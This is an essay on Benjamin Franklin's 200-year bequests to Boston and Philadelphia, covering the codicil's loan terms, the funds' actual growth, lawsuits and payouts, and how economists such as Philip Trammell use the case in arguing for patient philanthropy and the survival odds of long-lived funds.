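# Benjamin Franklin's 200-year bequest and the case for patient philanthropy

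## Franklin's plan and its arithmetic, 1785 to 1790

When Benjamin Franklin died in Philadelphia in April 1790, he left £1,000 to that city and £1,000 to Boston, where he was born. Each city was to lend its money at interest to young tradesmen for 200 years, spend most of the fund on public works after the first 100, and pay out the rest at the end. By 1990, according to HistoryNet, the funds had reached about $4.5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia, well short of what Franklin had forecast.

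Franklin's bequest now comes up in debates about when to give to charity. Supporters of patient philanthropy hold that donors can sometimes do more good by investing their money, possibly for longer than a lifetime, and giving it away later. Franklin is one of the few donors who tried something like this over two centuries, and he left written terms and a forecast to check the results against.

Franklin made the gift in a codicil, an addition to his will. It set up two trusts, through which the cities held and managed money for the benefit of their young craftsmen. Both trusts were to grow by compound interest, which is earned on earlier interest as well as on the original sum. Simple interest is earned on the original sum alone. The two differ little over a year or two, but over 100 years at 5%, £1,000 grows to £6,000 with simple interest and £131,501 with compound interest.

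Franklin's forecasts are all nominal, meaning that they measure growth in money and make no allowance for rising prices. A real return subtracts the rise in prices. If prices go up 2% a year, a fund earning 5% gains only about 3% a year in what it can buy. After a century, the fund holds 131 times as much money as at the start but can buy only about 18 times as much.

### Fortunate Richard

Franklin seems to have got the idea from a French joke. He had made his name partly with *Poor Richard's Almanack*, which was full of maxims about thrift. In 1785 Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in *Testament de M. Fortuné Ricard*, turned Poor Richard into Fortunate Richard, a provincial arithmetic teacher who leaves five lots of 100 livres, the French money of the day, in his will. The first lot is to grow for 100 years, the second for 200, and so on up to 500. At 5%, the rate Franklin later chose,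 the first comes to about 13,150 livres, the second to 1.7 million, the third to 227 million, the fourth to 30 billion and the fifth to almost 4 trillion. Ricard's will assigns all of it to utopian schemes.

Retellings differ on whether Mathon de la Cour was mocking Franklin, but what remains of their dealings points to a friendly joke. Hays (1908), in *Calendar of the Papers of Benjamin Franklin*, summarised a letter of 30 June 1785 in which Mathon de la Cour told Franklin that Lyon's academy had elected him a member. He added an essay on the laws of Lycurgus "by the Author of the Testament de Fortune Ricard". He would hardly have mentioned the *Testament* in a letter of congratulation if he had written it as an insult. Franklin also shared the work. The minister and political writer Richard Price printed an English translation at the back of his *Observations on the Importance of the American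 Revolution*, and the catalogue Radical Translations notes that Price's preface credited Franklin with bringing him the original. Mathon de la Cour also founded a charitable society in Lyon, so he was unlikely to sneer at the idea of leaving money for the public good.

Franklin answered the letter, but what he wrote is less certain. According to *People in the 1990s had their mortgages financed thanks to Benjamin Franklin* (2013), an anonymous blog post and thin evidence, he thanked Mathon de la Cour for a great idea and announced that he would leave £1,000 to each of his two cities. He may have done so, but the main document of *The Last Will and Testament of Benjamin Franklin*, which he signed in July 1788, contains no such gift. It left £2,000 to Pennsylvania for making the River Schuylkill navigable. He cancelled that gift only in the codicil of 23 June 1789, explaining that nobody was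 likely to start on the river for many years and that he had since "entertained another idea". If he had settled on the loan scheme in 1785, he must have dropped it and come back to it. The codicil does not mention Ricard.

### The terms of the codicil

The reasons he does give are personal. He had learned printing in Boston, and two friends in Philadelphia had lent him the money to set up in business. He called these loans "the foundation of my fortune". He wanted to do the same for other young men, and he thought that "good apprentices are most likely to make good citizens". The money would come from his salary as President of Pennsylvania, the head of the state's government. He believed that public office should carry no profit and had always meant to give the salary away.

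A borrower had to be a married craftsman under 25 who had served his apprenticeship in the town and fulfilled its duties. At least two respectable citizens had to vouch for his character and act as sureties, promising to repay the loan if he did not. He could borrow between £15 and £60 at 5% a year, and every year he paid the interest plus a tenth of the sum borrowed. On a £60 loan, the yearly payment falls from £9 in the first year to £6.30 in the tenth, and the interest totals £16.50.

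The managers were to lend each repayment out again. If a fund of £1,000 were fully on loan, it would take in £100 of principal and £50 of interest in the first year. Lending all £150 to new borrowers would bring the total on loan to £1,050. In this way the money could compound for a century while being lent to one bricklayer or baker after another.

In Boston, the managers were the selectmen, who governed the town, and the ministers of its oldest Episcopalian, Congregational and Presbyterian churches. In Philadelphia, the city corporation managed the fund. None of the managers would be paid. Franklin told them to keep a register of borrowers and sureties, and to write the loans in Spanish silver dollars or the equivalent in gold. This protected the fund against failing paper money but not against a general rise in prices. If too many young men applied, each would get a smaller loan. If the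 fund outgrew Boston's needs, the managers could lend to other towns in Massachusetts.

Franklin expected each fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years. Boston's managers were then to spend £100,000 on the public works they judged most useful, such as fortifications, bridges, aqueducts, public buildings, baths and pavements. For Philadelphia, he recommended piping in water from Wissahickon Creek if nobody had done it by then. He had noticed that buildings and paving stop rain from soaking into the ground, so the wells of old cities gradually go bad. He also again recommended work on the Schuylkill.

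Franklin estimated that the remaining £31,000, lent out again for a second century, would grow to £4,061,000. The inhabitants of each city would decide how to use £1,061,000 of that, and the state government would get £3 million. He gave no instructions after that, "not presuming to carry my views farther".

Franklin wrote that, given the accidents that can happen over such a long time, he had perhaps "too much flattered" himself "with a vain fancy" that the plan would run without interruption. Still, he thought it workable and trusted that people would find ways around the difficulties he could not foresee. He also provided that if one city refused the money, the other would get both sums, and that if both refused, the £2,000 would return to his estate.

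### The sums

Money growing at 5% a year multiplies by 1.05^100, or about 131.5, in a century. Franklin rounded that to 131. He then used the rounded figure again, since £31,000 times 131 is exactly the £4,061,000 in the codicil.

| Each fund | Franklin's figure | Exact sum at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Year 100, before any spending | £131,000 | £131,501 |
| Left after £100,000 of public works | £31,000 | £31,501 |
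| Year 200 | £4,061,000 | £4,142,455 |
| Year 200, with nothing spent at year 100 | none given | £17,292,581 |

The rounding has little effect on the final sum, but the withdrawal at year 100 greatly reduces it. If the managers left the money alone at year 100, each fund would reach about £17.3 million at year 200. The £100,000 for bridges and baths would have grown to £13.15 million of that, so Franklin was giving up about three-quarters of the possible final sum to have the public works a century earlier.

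Even the smaller total assumes that the fund grows at the full 5%, which requires every pound to be on loan all the time, every loan to be repaid by the borrower or his sureties, and management to cost nothing. Franklin hoped that "no part of the money will at any time be dead", but even a slightly lower growth rate greatly reduces the total over a century. If a tenth of the fund always sits idle, it grows at 4.5% and reaches about £81,600 at year 100. If bad debts or salaries take one percentage point a year, it grows at 4% and reaches about £50,500. In either case the managers cannot pay for £100,000 of public works, let alone carry £31,000 into the second century.

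The demand for loans looks like the weakest part of the forecast. At year 50, a fund growing on schedule would hold about £11,500, enough for 191 loans of £60 at once. At year 100 it would hold enough for nearly 2,200, and the managers would need even more borrowers than that, because most borrowers would already have repaid part of their loans. Every borrower had to be a married craftsman under 25 with a local apprenticeship and two willing sureties. Franklin allowed for lending to other towns, but he never raised the £60 limit, and the plan assumes that young men would still be serving apprenticeships in the 1980s. Official reports from 1836 and 1837, reprinted in Philadelphia Reflections' *Franklin Teaches Investing to Boston and Philadelphia*, already describe unpaid loans in both cities and very few new ones in Boston.

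History News Network's *After His Bequest to Boost the Laboring Class* reports that Franklin's 5% interest rate was below the market rate of the time. This should have made the loans attractive to qualified borrowers, but it also slowed the fund's growth. If the market rate was 6%, for example, £1,000 lent at that rate would have grown to about £339,000 in 100 years, over £200,000 more than Franklin's plan could produce.

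### Loans from the first year

Unlike Fortuné Ricard's will, under which nobody receives anything for a century, Franklin's plan called for lending to begin within a year of his death. Each £1,000 would immediately cover 16 loans of £60 or 66 of £15, and every loan was itself a small act of charity. In his *Introduction* to *Benjamin Franklin and the Invention of Microfinance*, Bruce Yenawine describes the trusts as a way to produce ever more capital for industrious people to use, with the public works as an additional benefit. HistoryNet likens the terms to those of the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, which makes small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away.

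Franklin set up a loan fund that would be useful every year, and he expected it to produce two very large sums along the way. The bequest was therefore not a pure case of waiting, in which a donor seeks the highest available return and holds the money until a better time to give. His reason for cancelling the river gift, that the money might have sat idle for years, is consistent with this. His forecast of £4,061,000 counts only the money in the fund. If a loan helped a young cooper start a shop in 1795, the forecast leaves out any benefit to the cooper, his family and his customers.

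Boston was delighted with the bequest. Yenawine's *Benjamin Franklin and the Invention of Microfinance* quotes the town's letter of 1 June 1790 to Franklin's executors, which promised to pursue cheerfully "Every Step to Carry into full Effect his Benevolent plan". Franklin had asked for the money to be paid within six months, but the executors first had to turn public securities into cash. Boston got its money in March 1791 and Philadelphia in May, according to the Raab Collection's *The Funds For Benjamin Franklin's Final Gift Back to his Birth City*, an autograph dealer's account of one of the salary orders behind the gift.

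## What happened to the two funds, 1790 to the 1990s

Boston's managers made their first loans in early May 1791, and for a few years they kept nearly all the money on loan to young craftsmen. Michael Meyer, who wrote *Benjamin Franklin's Last Bet*, a history of the bequest, says in KALW's *Ben Franklin's effort to define America* (2022) that reading the early ledgers is like watching a village assemble, with roughly one borrower for each trade. Within twenty years, applicants were becoming scarce.

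### Loans and defaults

William Minot, treasurer of the Boston fund, counted 255 loans in the 45 years to December 1836. The managers had made 164 by July 1811 and only 91 after that. Sureties had repaid at least 50 of those 91, wholly or in part. In the five years before Minot wrote, the managers averaged no more than one new loan a year. His letter appears in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, alongside an April 1837 report by a committee of Philadelphia's Common Council.

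Philadelphia's fund was in a worse state. It had lent to 193 people, mostly $260 each, and 112 still had open accounts, of whom 109 were in breach of Franklin's terms. Nineteen had never paid anything, though some had owed the money for as long as 34 years, and 58 of the bonds were so old that the statute of limitations might bar collection. On paper the fund held $23,627, but the committee calculated that 45 years at 5% should have produced $39,833. The committee called full recovery hopeless and thought the $16,192 that borrowers had paid in over the past ten years was a better guide to the fund's value.

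*Follow the Money*, Smith's review of Meyer's book, mentions only two Boston defaulters, one of them Paul Revere's son-in-law. That is hard to reconcile with Minot's letter, unless a loan repaid by the sureties does not count as a default.

Borrowing stopped partly because few people would act as sureties once they learned that sureties often had to pay. Factories were also replacing the workshops in which an apprentice could expect to become a master, so fewer young men met Franklin's conditions or wanted to set up on their own. Boston relaxed the rules to admit anyone who worked as a mechanic or meant to, but this had little effect. Smith adds that borrowers could increasingly find loans below 5%, but this probably came later. In 1836 an insurance company was paying the Boston fund about 5⅓% on its deposits, so a craftsman who could borrow at 5% was still getting a bargain.

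According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), loans made up less than 6% of Boston's fund by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866. The managers made no loans to craftsmen after 1886.

### Where the idle money went

From about 1819 Boston's managers put unused money into debts that fell due within five years. In 1827 Minot moved most of it to the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, where it stayed until 1931. Between December 1836 and July 1891 the fund grew from $24,326 to $391,169, or about 5.2% a year, slightly more than the 5% Franklin had assumed. By then Boston had largely given up on the loans he wanted. The fund missed his forecast because it grew by only about 3.8% a year in its first 45 years. Minot admitted that until about 1816 nobody had taken much care to make it grow.

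Philadelphia found no comparable place to invest its money. In 1838 John Thomason, the fund's treasurer, bought stock in the Philadelphia Gas Works. He was presumably the same John Thomason who had chaired the previous year's critical committee. Smith writes that the purchase slowed the fund's growth and made it a tool of corruption and patronage.

Chase's *Some Great Trusts in the United States* (1897) put the funds' centenary values at $391,169 in Boston and $87,600 in Philadelphia. Franklin had projected £131,000, or $581,640, for each. Both funds started with $4,444, so Boston's had grown at about 4.6% a year and Philadelphia's at about 3.0%.

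### The heirs' suit and the first payout

Before either city could spend anything, some of Franklin's descendants sued for the money. According to a newspaper of the time, archived in Utah Digital Newspapers, they mainly argued that the will tied up property in a perpetuity without being truly charitable, because the borrowers paid interest. They also argued that nobody could carry out the terms because apprentices had disappeared.

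The heirs lost on a narrow point. In *Franklin's Estate*, decided in July 1892, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania was willing to assume that the long accumulation was illegal. But it held that a city had no power to act as trustee for a private family, so the probate court could not make Philadelphia account to the heirs. The Supreme Court never decided whether Franklin's 200-year plan was lawful. A suit in another court also failed, and the heirs lost their last appeal in May 1893.

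Boston's managers paid $329,300 to the city treasurer in January 1894 and kept about $102,400 for the second century. The city had planned to use its share to pay off the debt on Franklin Park, but the managers chose a trade school instead, then spent ten years arguing with city officials over who controlled the money. The state's highest court settled the dispute in 1904 by removing the aldermen from the board and appointing new managers, according to Appalachian State University's *Additional Info on Problems in Boston and Philadelphia*. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie matched the fund with $408,396. The managers spent $438,529 on the building and equipment, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, and the school opened as the Franklin Union in September 1908 with 533 students.

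In 1897 Philadelphia planned to put $88,338 towards an art gallery in Fairmount Park, but it changed its mind. By 1907 the fund had reached $172,350, and $133,076 of that went to the Franklin Institute, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*. The money helped create the science museum the institute opened in 1934. Philadelphia began the fund's second round with the remaining amount, about $39,300.

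### The second century

Boston moved its money from the insurer into a range of securities in 1931, and by February 1959 the fund was worth $1,578,098. By then the school wanted the money, and in 1958 the legislature had passed a law to end the trust early and give everything to the school, provided that the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court agreed.

The court refused in 1960. The school's side argued that Franklin's only purpose was to lend to young craftsmen, which had become impossible. The judges replied that he had also meant to make large gifts to the public after 100 and 200 years, and that the second gift was still possible. They called it "unimportant" that the fund would miss his forecast, and suggested that the managers could probably find a charitable use for the income in the meantime. Between 1960 and 1990, more than 7,000 medical students borrowed from the fund, according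 to Mental Floss's *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia*.

In 1977 legislators proposed giving the money to Boston University. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court advised that only judges, not the legislature, could redirect a charitable gift this way, and the plan failed. The trust expired on 30 June 1991. The Franklin school then argued that the 1958 law had merely been dormant and now entitled it to the fund. The court rejected that argument too in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993) and left the decision to the city and the state.

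The school got the money anyway. The legislature passed a new law in the school's favour and the governor signed it, according to a later note on a reprint of the *Boston Globe*'s report of the ruling (Nealon 1993). Mental Floss dates the award to 1994 but implies that the school won it in court.

Less is known about Philadelphia's second century. Meyer writes that the city tried to keep lending the money to tradespeople, and describes legal battles over whether women could borrow and whether nursing or dentistry counted as a trade. The blog post *People in the 1990s had their mortgages financed thanks to Benjamin Franklin* reports that from 1940 to 1990 the fund went mostly into mortgage loans.

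### The final totals and who received them

Published totals for 1990 run from $4.5 million to almost $5 million for Boston and from $520,000 to $2.3 million for Philadelphia. Most of the differences come from dates, rounding and one mistake.

In April 1990, *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) gave the value of the Boston fund as $4.5 million. The parties to the 1993 case agreed on $4,646,613.48, which newspapers rounded up to nearly $5 million.

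Philadelphia's $520,000 was only the city's share of the fund. Franklin's split gave the city 26%, which implies a total of $2 million, the figure Butterfield reported. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gave the $520,000 as if it were the whole fund. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans* gave a higher total of $2.3 million, which fits the state share of about $1.7 million in the Los Angeles Times' *Ben Franklin's Bequest Helps Students Pay for College*. The $2 million is probably a valuation from spring 1990, and the $2.3 million a later one.

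Accounts of the Franklin Institute's share differ for a similar reason. In April 1990 the state senate voted to give the institute the state's entire share, then about $1.5 million, and Mental Floss treats that vote as the outcome. But the law the governor signed split the state's share between the institute and Pennsylvania's community foundations, which are local charities that manage donated funds. The institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* puts its second gift at $850,000, exactly half of $1.7 million.

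Philadelphia's city government first wanted to spend its share on celebrations, including a concert by Aretha Franklin. After a public outcry, the mayor appointed a committee of Franklin scholars, who recommended grants for high school graduates learning a trade. The Philadelphia Foundation still ran trust funds for that purpose when Smith wrote. The community foundations used their portions in many ways. One in Williamsport put $64,000 into scholarships for technical students, and another gave $1,300 to a volunteer fire company. In Boston, the school was still teaching trades in 2022, and many of its students came from low-income families.

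### Returns and the exchange rate

Comparing the original £1,000 with the final balance understates how well the managers did, because each city withdrew about three-quarters of its fund partway through. Multiplying the fund's growth before the withdrawal by the growth of the remainder corrects for this. Boston's fund grew 88-fold by 1891, and the remainder grew 50-fold by 1991. Philadelphia's grew 39-fold by 1907, and the remainder grew between 51-fold and 59-fold by 1990, depending on which final total is right.

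Inflation hardly matters for the first century. US prices in 1890 were close to those of 1790, but by 1990 they were about 14 times as high. These figures come from the Consumer Price Index, extended by historians' estimates for the years before 1913.

| Growth per year | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| First century | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Second century | 4.0% | 4.7% to 4.9% |
| Both, with the first payout counted | 4.3% | 3.9% |
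| Both, after inflation | 2.9% | 2.5% to 2.6% |

How far the funds fell short of Franklin's target of £4,061,000 per city depends on the exchange rate. At the 1790 rate of $4.44 to the pound, the target is about $18 million, of which Boston reached about 26% and Philadelphia 11% to 13%. Bruce Yenawine's dissertation, *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (1995), uses this rate to compare a forecast of $36 million for the two cities with an actual $6.5 million. At the 1990 rate of about $1.78, the target is only $7.2 million, and Boston reached nearly two-thirds of it. Carosa must have used a rate close to this one in *The True Legacy of Ben Franklin's Last Will and Testament*, since he puts the shortfalls at nearly 33% for Boston and almost 70% for Philadelphia.

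The 1790 exchange rate is fairer because both cities held dollars from 1791 onwards, and $4,444 growing on Franklin's schedule becomes $18 million whatever happens to sterling. Measured against the lower target, the managers' results look better simply because the pound fell.

### Same rules, different managers

The two funds make a rare natural experiment because they began within months of each other with the same sum and rules, and differed only in their city and managers. Whitfield Bell, the historian who chaired Philadelphia's committee, told Butterfield that Boston ended up with more because it had invested more wisely.

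That is true only of the first century. Around 1890 Boston had about 4.5 times as much as Philadelphia. Carosa puts the ratio at five to one in the early 1950s, but by the end it was about two to one. A single fund with Boston's growth in the first century and Philadelphia's in the second would have finished with roughly $9 million to $11 million.

The early gap has a fairly clear cause. Unlike Boston, Philadelphia mostly did not pursue the sureties who had guaranteed its loans. In the 1830s each fund had a book value of about $24,000, but most of Boston's was earning over 5% at an insurance company, while much of Philadelphia's consisted of old debts that nobody had tried to collect.

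The court's history of the Boston fund shows that elected aldermen helped manage it from 1822 to 1902, a period that includes its best decades. This does not support Carosa, who blames politicians and contrasts Philadelphia's political committee with a Boston fund that stayed in private hands for longer. Unlike Philadelphia's committee, Boston's aldermen left the money with a competent institution.

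The reason Philadelphia caught up after the 1950s is less clear. If the blog post is right about the mortgages, they would have paid well as interest rates rose. Boston's fund had gone back to lending, and by the time of the 1993 case, three-quarters of it was in outstanding loans. From 1959 to 1991 Boston's fund roughly tripled while consumer prices rose almost fivefold, so it lost more than a third of its purchasing power. If the medical students borrowed cheaply, some of that loss benefited them.

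Whether Boston did better also depends on what one thinks the money was for. Meyer prefers Philadelphia because it stayed closer to Franklin's wish to help tradespeople. Yenawine faults both cities for not keeping the money on loan. Philadelphia did keep lending in its first half-century, but too few borrowers repaid to keep the money circulating.

### Would shares have done better?

At Franklin's 5%, the bequests could not have come close to yielding billions in today's dollars, though Smith writes that with proper management they should have. David Rose, an investor whom Carosa quotes, claims more cautiously that if the funds had bought stakes in the borrowers' businesses, they would either have lost all their money early in the 19th century or be worth tens of billions of dollars. Turning $4,444 into about $20 billion in 200 years takes a return of roughly 8% a year, with nothing withdrawn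 for a school or a museum.

The codicil told the managers to make loans, so they had no clear right to buy shares. Philanthropy Roundtable's remark that Boston "played the stock market" in its first century is wrong, since most of the money sat with the insurer. If the managers had been free to choose in 1791, they would have had few options. One was the new federal debt, some of which paid 6%, as certificates at the Massachusetts Historical Society show. At 6% a year, $4,444 would have grown to about $1.5 million in a century, but the government could repay the debt in instalments, and the managers would then have had to find another investment that paid as well. Another option was the Massachusetts Bank, whose stock was returning 16% on its par (face) value by 1791, according to Financial History (2015). Buyers would probably have paid well above par for shares in such a profitable bank,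 and so earned less than 16%.

Early American shares also did not reliably beat safer investments. In *Stocks for the Long Run? Sometimes Yes, Sometimes No* (2024), Edward McQuarrie rebuilt the record of American stocks and bonds back to the 1790s and found that the two performed about equally well until the early 1940s. A trustee in 1827 who chose an insurance company paying over 5% therefore gave up much less than the later record would suggest.

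The argument for shares is far stronger after the Second World War, when Boston's managers could buy them. Carosa compares the fund with a private trust the industrialist Jacob Schoellkopf set up in Buffalo in 1928 on Franklin's model, but without major limits on its investments. During the 1950s Schoellkopf's trust grew by 285% and Boston's fund by 75%. Shares in large American companies returned roughly 10% a year from 1959 to 1991, with dividends reinvested. At that rate Boston's $1.58 million would have grown to about $34 million, nearly twice what Franklin had forecast.

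## Trammell's argument and his use of Franklin, 2011 to 2025

Around 2010 the economist Robin Hanson asked on his blog why nobody had copied Franklin's bequest. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed him to several people who had, mostly without success. In *Let Us Give To Future*, published on Overcoming Bias in 2011, Hanson concluded that many donors want to help people in the distant future but the law stops them, largely because of fears that their funds would come to dominate the economy.

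Hanson thought the world would be better off if donors were allowed to save for centuries. A larger share of the world's income would then go into investment, interest rates would fall, and markets would give more weight to the distant future. Consumption would fall at first but later rise higher than it otherwise would have. Tyler Cowen, another economist, objected that investment returns might fall below the rate of economic growth. Hanson replied that they had historically stayed above it.

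In an earlier post, quoted in *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, Hanson calculated that money growing at 2% a year for 12,000 years multiplies by more than 10^100, even after allowing for a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody receives it. The calculation leaves out how much it will cost to help people by then. If everyone else's wealth also grows at 2%, the fund's share of the world's wealth never changes. Philip Trammell, an economics researcher at Oxford, offered a reason to expect money to grow faster than the cost of doing good.

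### Why a patient donor gains by waiting

Trammell first set out the argument in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (2018). RPTP stands for "rate of pure time preference", which measures how much less people care about a benefit just because it comes later.

Suppose investments pay 7% a year. People then adjust their saving until they are indifferent between a dollar now and $1.07 next year. They require part of the extra seven cents because they expect to be richer next year, when a dollar will do less for them, and the rest because they are impatient. If impatience accounts for two percentage points, the cost of producing a given amount of welfare rises by only 5% a year. A donor who is not impatient can invest at 7%, give a year later and do about 2% more good.

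Over a century at those rates, the money grows 868-fold, but the good it can do grows only about 6.6-fold. The second figure measures the actual gain, which is far smaller than the sums people usually cite to promote compound interest.

Trammell added a second source of the gain in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). People also care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they leave less for later generations than an impartial donor would want. He gave the example of land, where a 100-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning a plot outright. Someone who buys the plot and sells the lease therefore pays about 10% of the full price for the land's use after the first century. This implies that buyers discount future rents at an annual rate about 2.3 percentage points above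 the rate at which they expect rents to grow.

The cost of helping the very poor may be rising faster than 7% a year, because their countries are developing and other donors are using up the cheapest opportunities. Trammell accepts that giving now is better while this continues, but he argues that it cannot last. A donor can always give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves, and in his example the cost of doing good that way rises by only 5% a year. The cheapest way of doing good cannot cost more than this one, so waiting must eventually become better than giving now.

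Taken literally, this implies that the donor should invest forever and never give. Trammell answers that the opportunity will end at some point. Someone may be about to seize the fund, savings may become so plentiful that returns fall, or the world may be about to end, in which case the donor should give everything away on the last day.

Trammell's argument depends on people really being impatient. When a commenter pointed out that financial advisers ask clients about risk but never about pure time preference, Trammell called this good evidence against him. What looks like impatience may be a reasonable suspicion that a promised payment will never arrive. He still thought the evidence favoured real impatience on balance, but he considered this assumption the one most likely to be wrong.

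Trammell's paper *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) adds other donors to the model. If impatient donors already fund a cause, they spend heavily now and leave little for later, so a patient donor's money usually does more good later. He concludes that under standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their money in most circumstances. He has estimated that a donor who starts with as much money as one impatient funder of a narrow cause should begin spending after about 50 years. A donor who wants to raise human consumption in general should wait until the fund owns a large share of the world's wealth, perhaps for 1,000 years. He added that such a fund would probably never reach that point.

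### The 279-year example

Trammell considered a case in which poverty disappears, to show how little his argument depends on future poverty. One donor gives a dollar to the world's poorest people today. Another invests a dollar at 4.4% a year for 279 years, then gives the proceeds to typical investors in rich countries. Those investors' incomes grow by 2% a year, and by then they need help far less than anyone does now.

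The invested dollar grows to about $165,000 (1.044^279), while incomes rise about 250-fold (1.02^279). If an extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income, each future dollar does 1/250 as much good as a dollar given to a rich-country investor today, and 165,000 of them do 660 times as much. If the poorest people today live on a hundredth of that investor's income, a dollar given to them now does 100 times as much. Investing the dollar and giving later therefore does more than six times as much good as giving it to the poorest today.

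Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that this requires the donor to be a utilitarian who adds up welfare and gives no extra weight to the badly off. It also requires that extra money keep improving people's lives at incomes far above any that economists have observed. He admitted that nobody knows whether it does, but thought that most of the value of waiting lies in the chance that someone invents expensive new ways to make people happier. He meant giving to the future rich as a lower limit rather than a recommendation, since there would presumably be a better use for a fund that could wait 279 years.

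This lower limit depends heavily on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If doubling someone's income cuts that value to a quarter instead of a half, the $165,000 does only about 2.6 times as much good as a dollar given to a rich investor today, while a dollar given to the poorest does 10,000 times as much. Waiting still does more good eventually, because the return remains slightly above the rise in the cost of welfare, but it takes about 2,700 years.

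### What Trammell says about Franklin

None of this reasoning relies on Franklin's bequest. Trammell brings it up only when he asks whether anyone has tried the strategy. He calls the bequest a "partial success" and says there have been too few such trusts to support firm conclusions.

In the interview, Wiblin asked for examples of organisations that had saved for a very long time and become much more influential. Trammell said that explicit attempts had produced no "amazing successes". He thought Franklin might have done more good than by spending the money at once, though nothing "astronomical".

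He was speaking from memory and got some details wrong. He said the money was meant for building schools and did not mention the loans to tradesmen. He also thought Philadelphia had spent its money after about 100 years, but the city kept part of it invested for the second century. And he blamed Boston's results on low-return municipal bonds, although an insurance company held most of the money for much of the first century.

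These slips do not affect his argument, which does not depend on Franklin's bequest. But the 279-year example would fail at the rate Boston's fund earned, 2.9% a year after inflation. At that rate, a dollar grows only about 2,900-fold in 279 years, and giving it to the poorest today would do more good than investing it.

### Can a fund last that long?

Gwern had already attacked the idea on historical grounds, in reply to Hanson's 12,000-year calculation. He cited an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century. At that rate, the chance of lasting 12,000 years is about 1 in 10^240, too small for any investment return to offset. He also pointed to the waqfs, Islamic charitable endowments meant to last forever, of which there must have been many tens of thousands and very few survive. Property in England was generally remarkably safe, but the Catholic Church, which once owned about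 a quarter of the country, lost its lands there, in his view because it had grown so rich.

Trammell replied in his paper that some of the failed institutions may not have been meant to be permanent. Gwern's argument was stronger here, because Islamic law did not allow a temporary waqf.

Trammell's next, stronger reply was that the waqfs did not fail independently. If a conqueror seizes every endowment in a region, the thousands of failures that historians may count all come from one conquest. If such a seizure has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, a fund has a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years, whether the region holds one waqf or a billion. A historian who finds a billion failed waqfs could easily conclude that the chance of survival was below one in a billion. Gwern answered that correlation widens the margin of error but does not change the observed failure rate. Both are right,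 but a wider margin means the risk could be much higher as well as lower. Correlation also weakens an idea that Wiblin raised, of splitting a fund in two whenever it gets too big, since a conqueror can take both halves.

They also disagreed about whether large funds attract more danger. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that waqfs had at times held between a tenth and about a quarter of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire before they were lost to seizure or to the First World War. But many small fortunes disappeared too, and a rich fund can pay for lawyers and lobbyists. He did not claim to know which effect is larger. The answer matters a great deal to his own plan, because a fund that waits until it owns a large share of the world's wealth will be a more tempting target than any waqf.

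Gwern later added the estate of Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron. Under his trustees, the estate's inflation-adjusted value fell from about $400 million to about $100 million over almost a century, even though the American economy grew, payouts were small, and there was no scandal or seizure. Some commenters on The Faculty Lounge's *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) blamed the trustees for the loss, while another thought much of the money may have been tied up in the family's declining lumber business.

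Burt's was a family trust, and Trammell sets family trusts aside because they have a poor record. Peter Thellusson's trust fits that record. Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his £600,000 to grow for distant descendants, and lawsuits consumed much of it over the next 62 years. But Burt's money shrank because of poor returns, which can happen to a charity just as easily.

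Franklin's closest imitator was Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer who began in 1936 to put $2.8 million into trusts meant to grow for 500 or 1,000 years. The beneficiaries included the Unitarian Church, Hartwick College and the state of Pennsylvania. Holdeen chose Pennsylvania in Franklin's honour, according to Now I Know's *Franklin’s Interest*. He hoped that Pennsylvanians would eventually be able to stop paying taxes. In 1977 an economist told a Pennsylvania court that the trusts would "absolutely own the world". At 5% a year, $2.8 million would grow to about 4 × 10^27 dollars after 1,000 years, so either the returns would have had to fall or somebody would have had to intervene.

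The courts let the trusts stand but made them pay out every year. In his paper, Trammell calls the case a "comical failure" and gives Holdeen's first name as James rather than Jonathan. In the interview, he said that Holdeen had wanted to make his descendants rich and that a judge let Holdeen's children have the money. In fact the money was for charity, and Avoision's *Methuselah Trusts, Compound Interest, and the Silent Legacy of Jonathan Holdeen* (2011) reports that Hartwick was receiving about $450,000 a year. Holdeen's charities kept their gifts and lost only the compounding. Most donors would be content with that, but it defeats the plan of a donor who wants the money to grow before it is spent.

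Smaller sums attract less attention. The suffragette Anna C. Mott left $1,000 to grow for a century, and in 2002 it paid $215,000 to Toledo, Ohio, a return of about 5.5% a year before inflation.

### A hazard rate of 0.5%

After what he called a "cursory look" at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years, Trammell tentatively estimated that those with clear aims and a plan to last had a hazard rate of about 0.5% a year. This is the yearly chance that a fund is lost to expropriation or to value drift, its gradual departure from the founder's aims. As an example of value drift, he described medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty and were living in palaces 200 years later.

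If the rate stays constant, a fund lasts 200 years on average (1 ÷ 0.005). Its chance of surviving for t years is e^(−0.005t), which is 61% for 100 years, 37% for 200, about 25% for the 279 years in the example, and 0.7% for 1,000.

The estimate is probably too low, because someone looking back over a thousand years will mostly find institutions that lasted long enough to become known. A small endowment that a dishonest steward emptied in 1350 may have left no trace.

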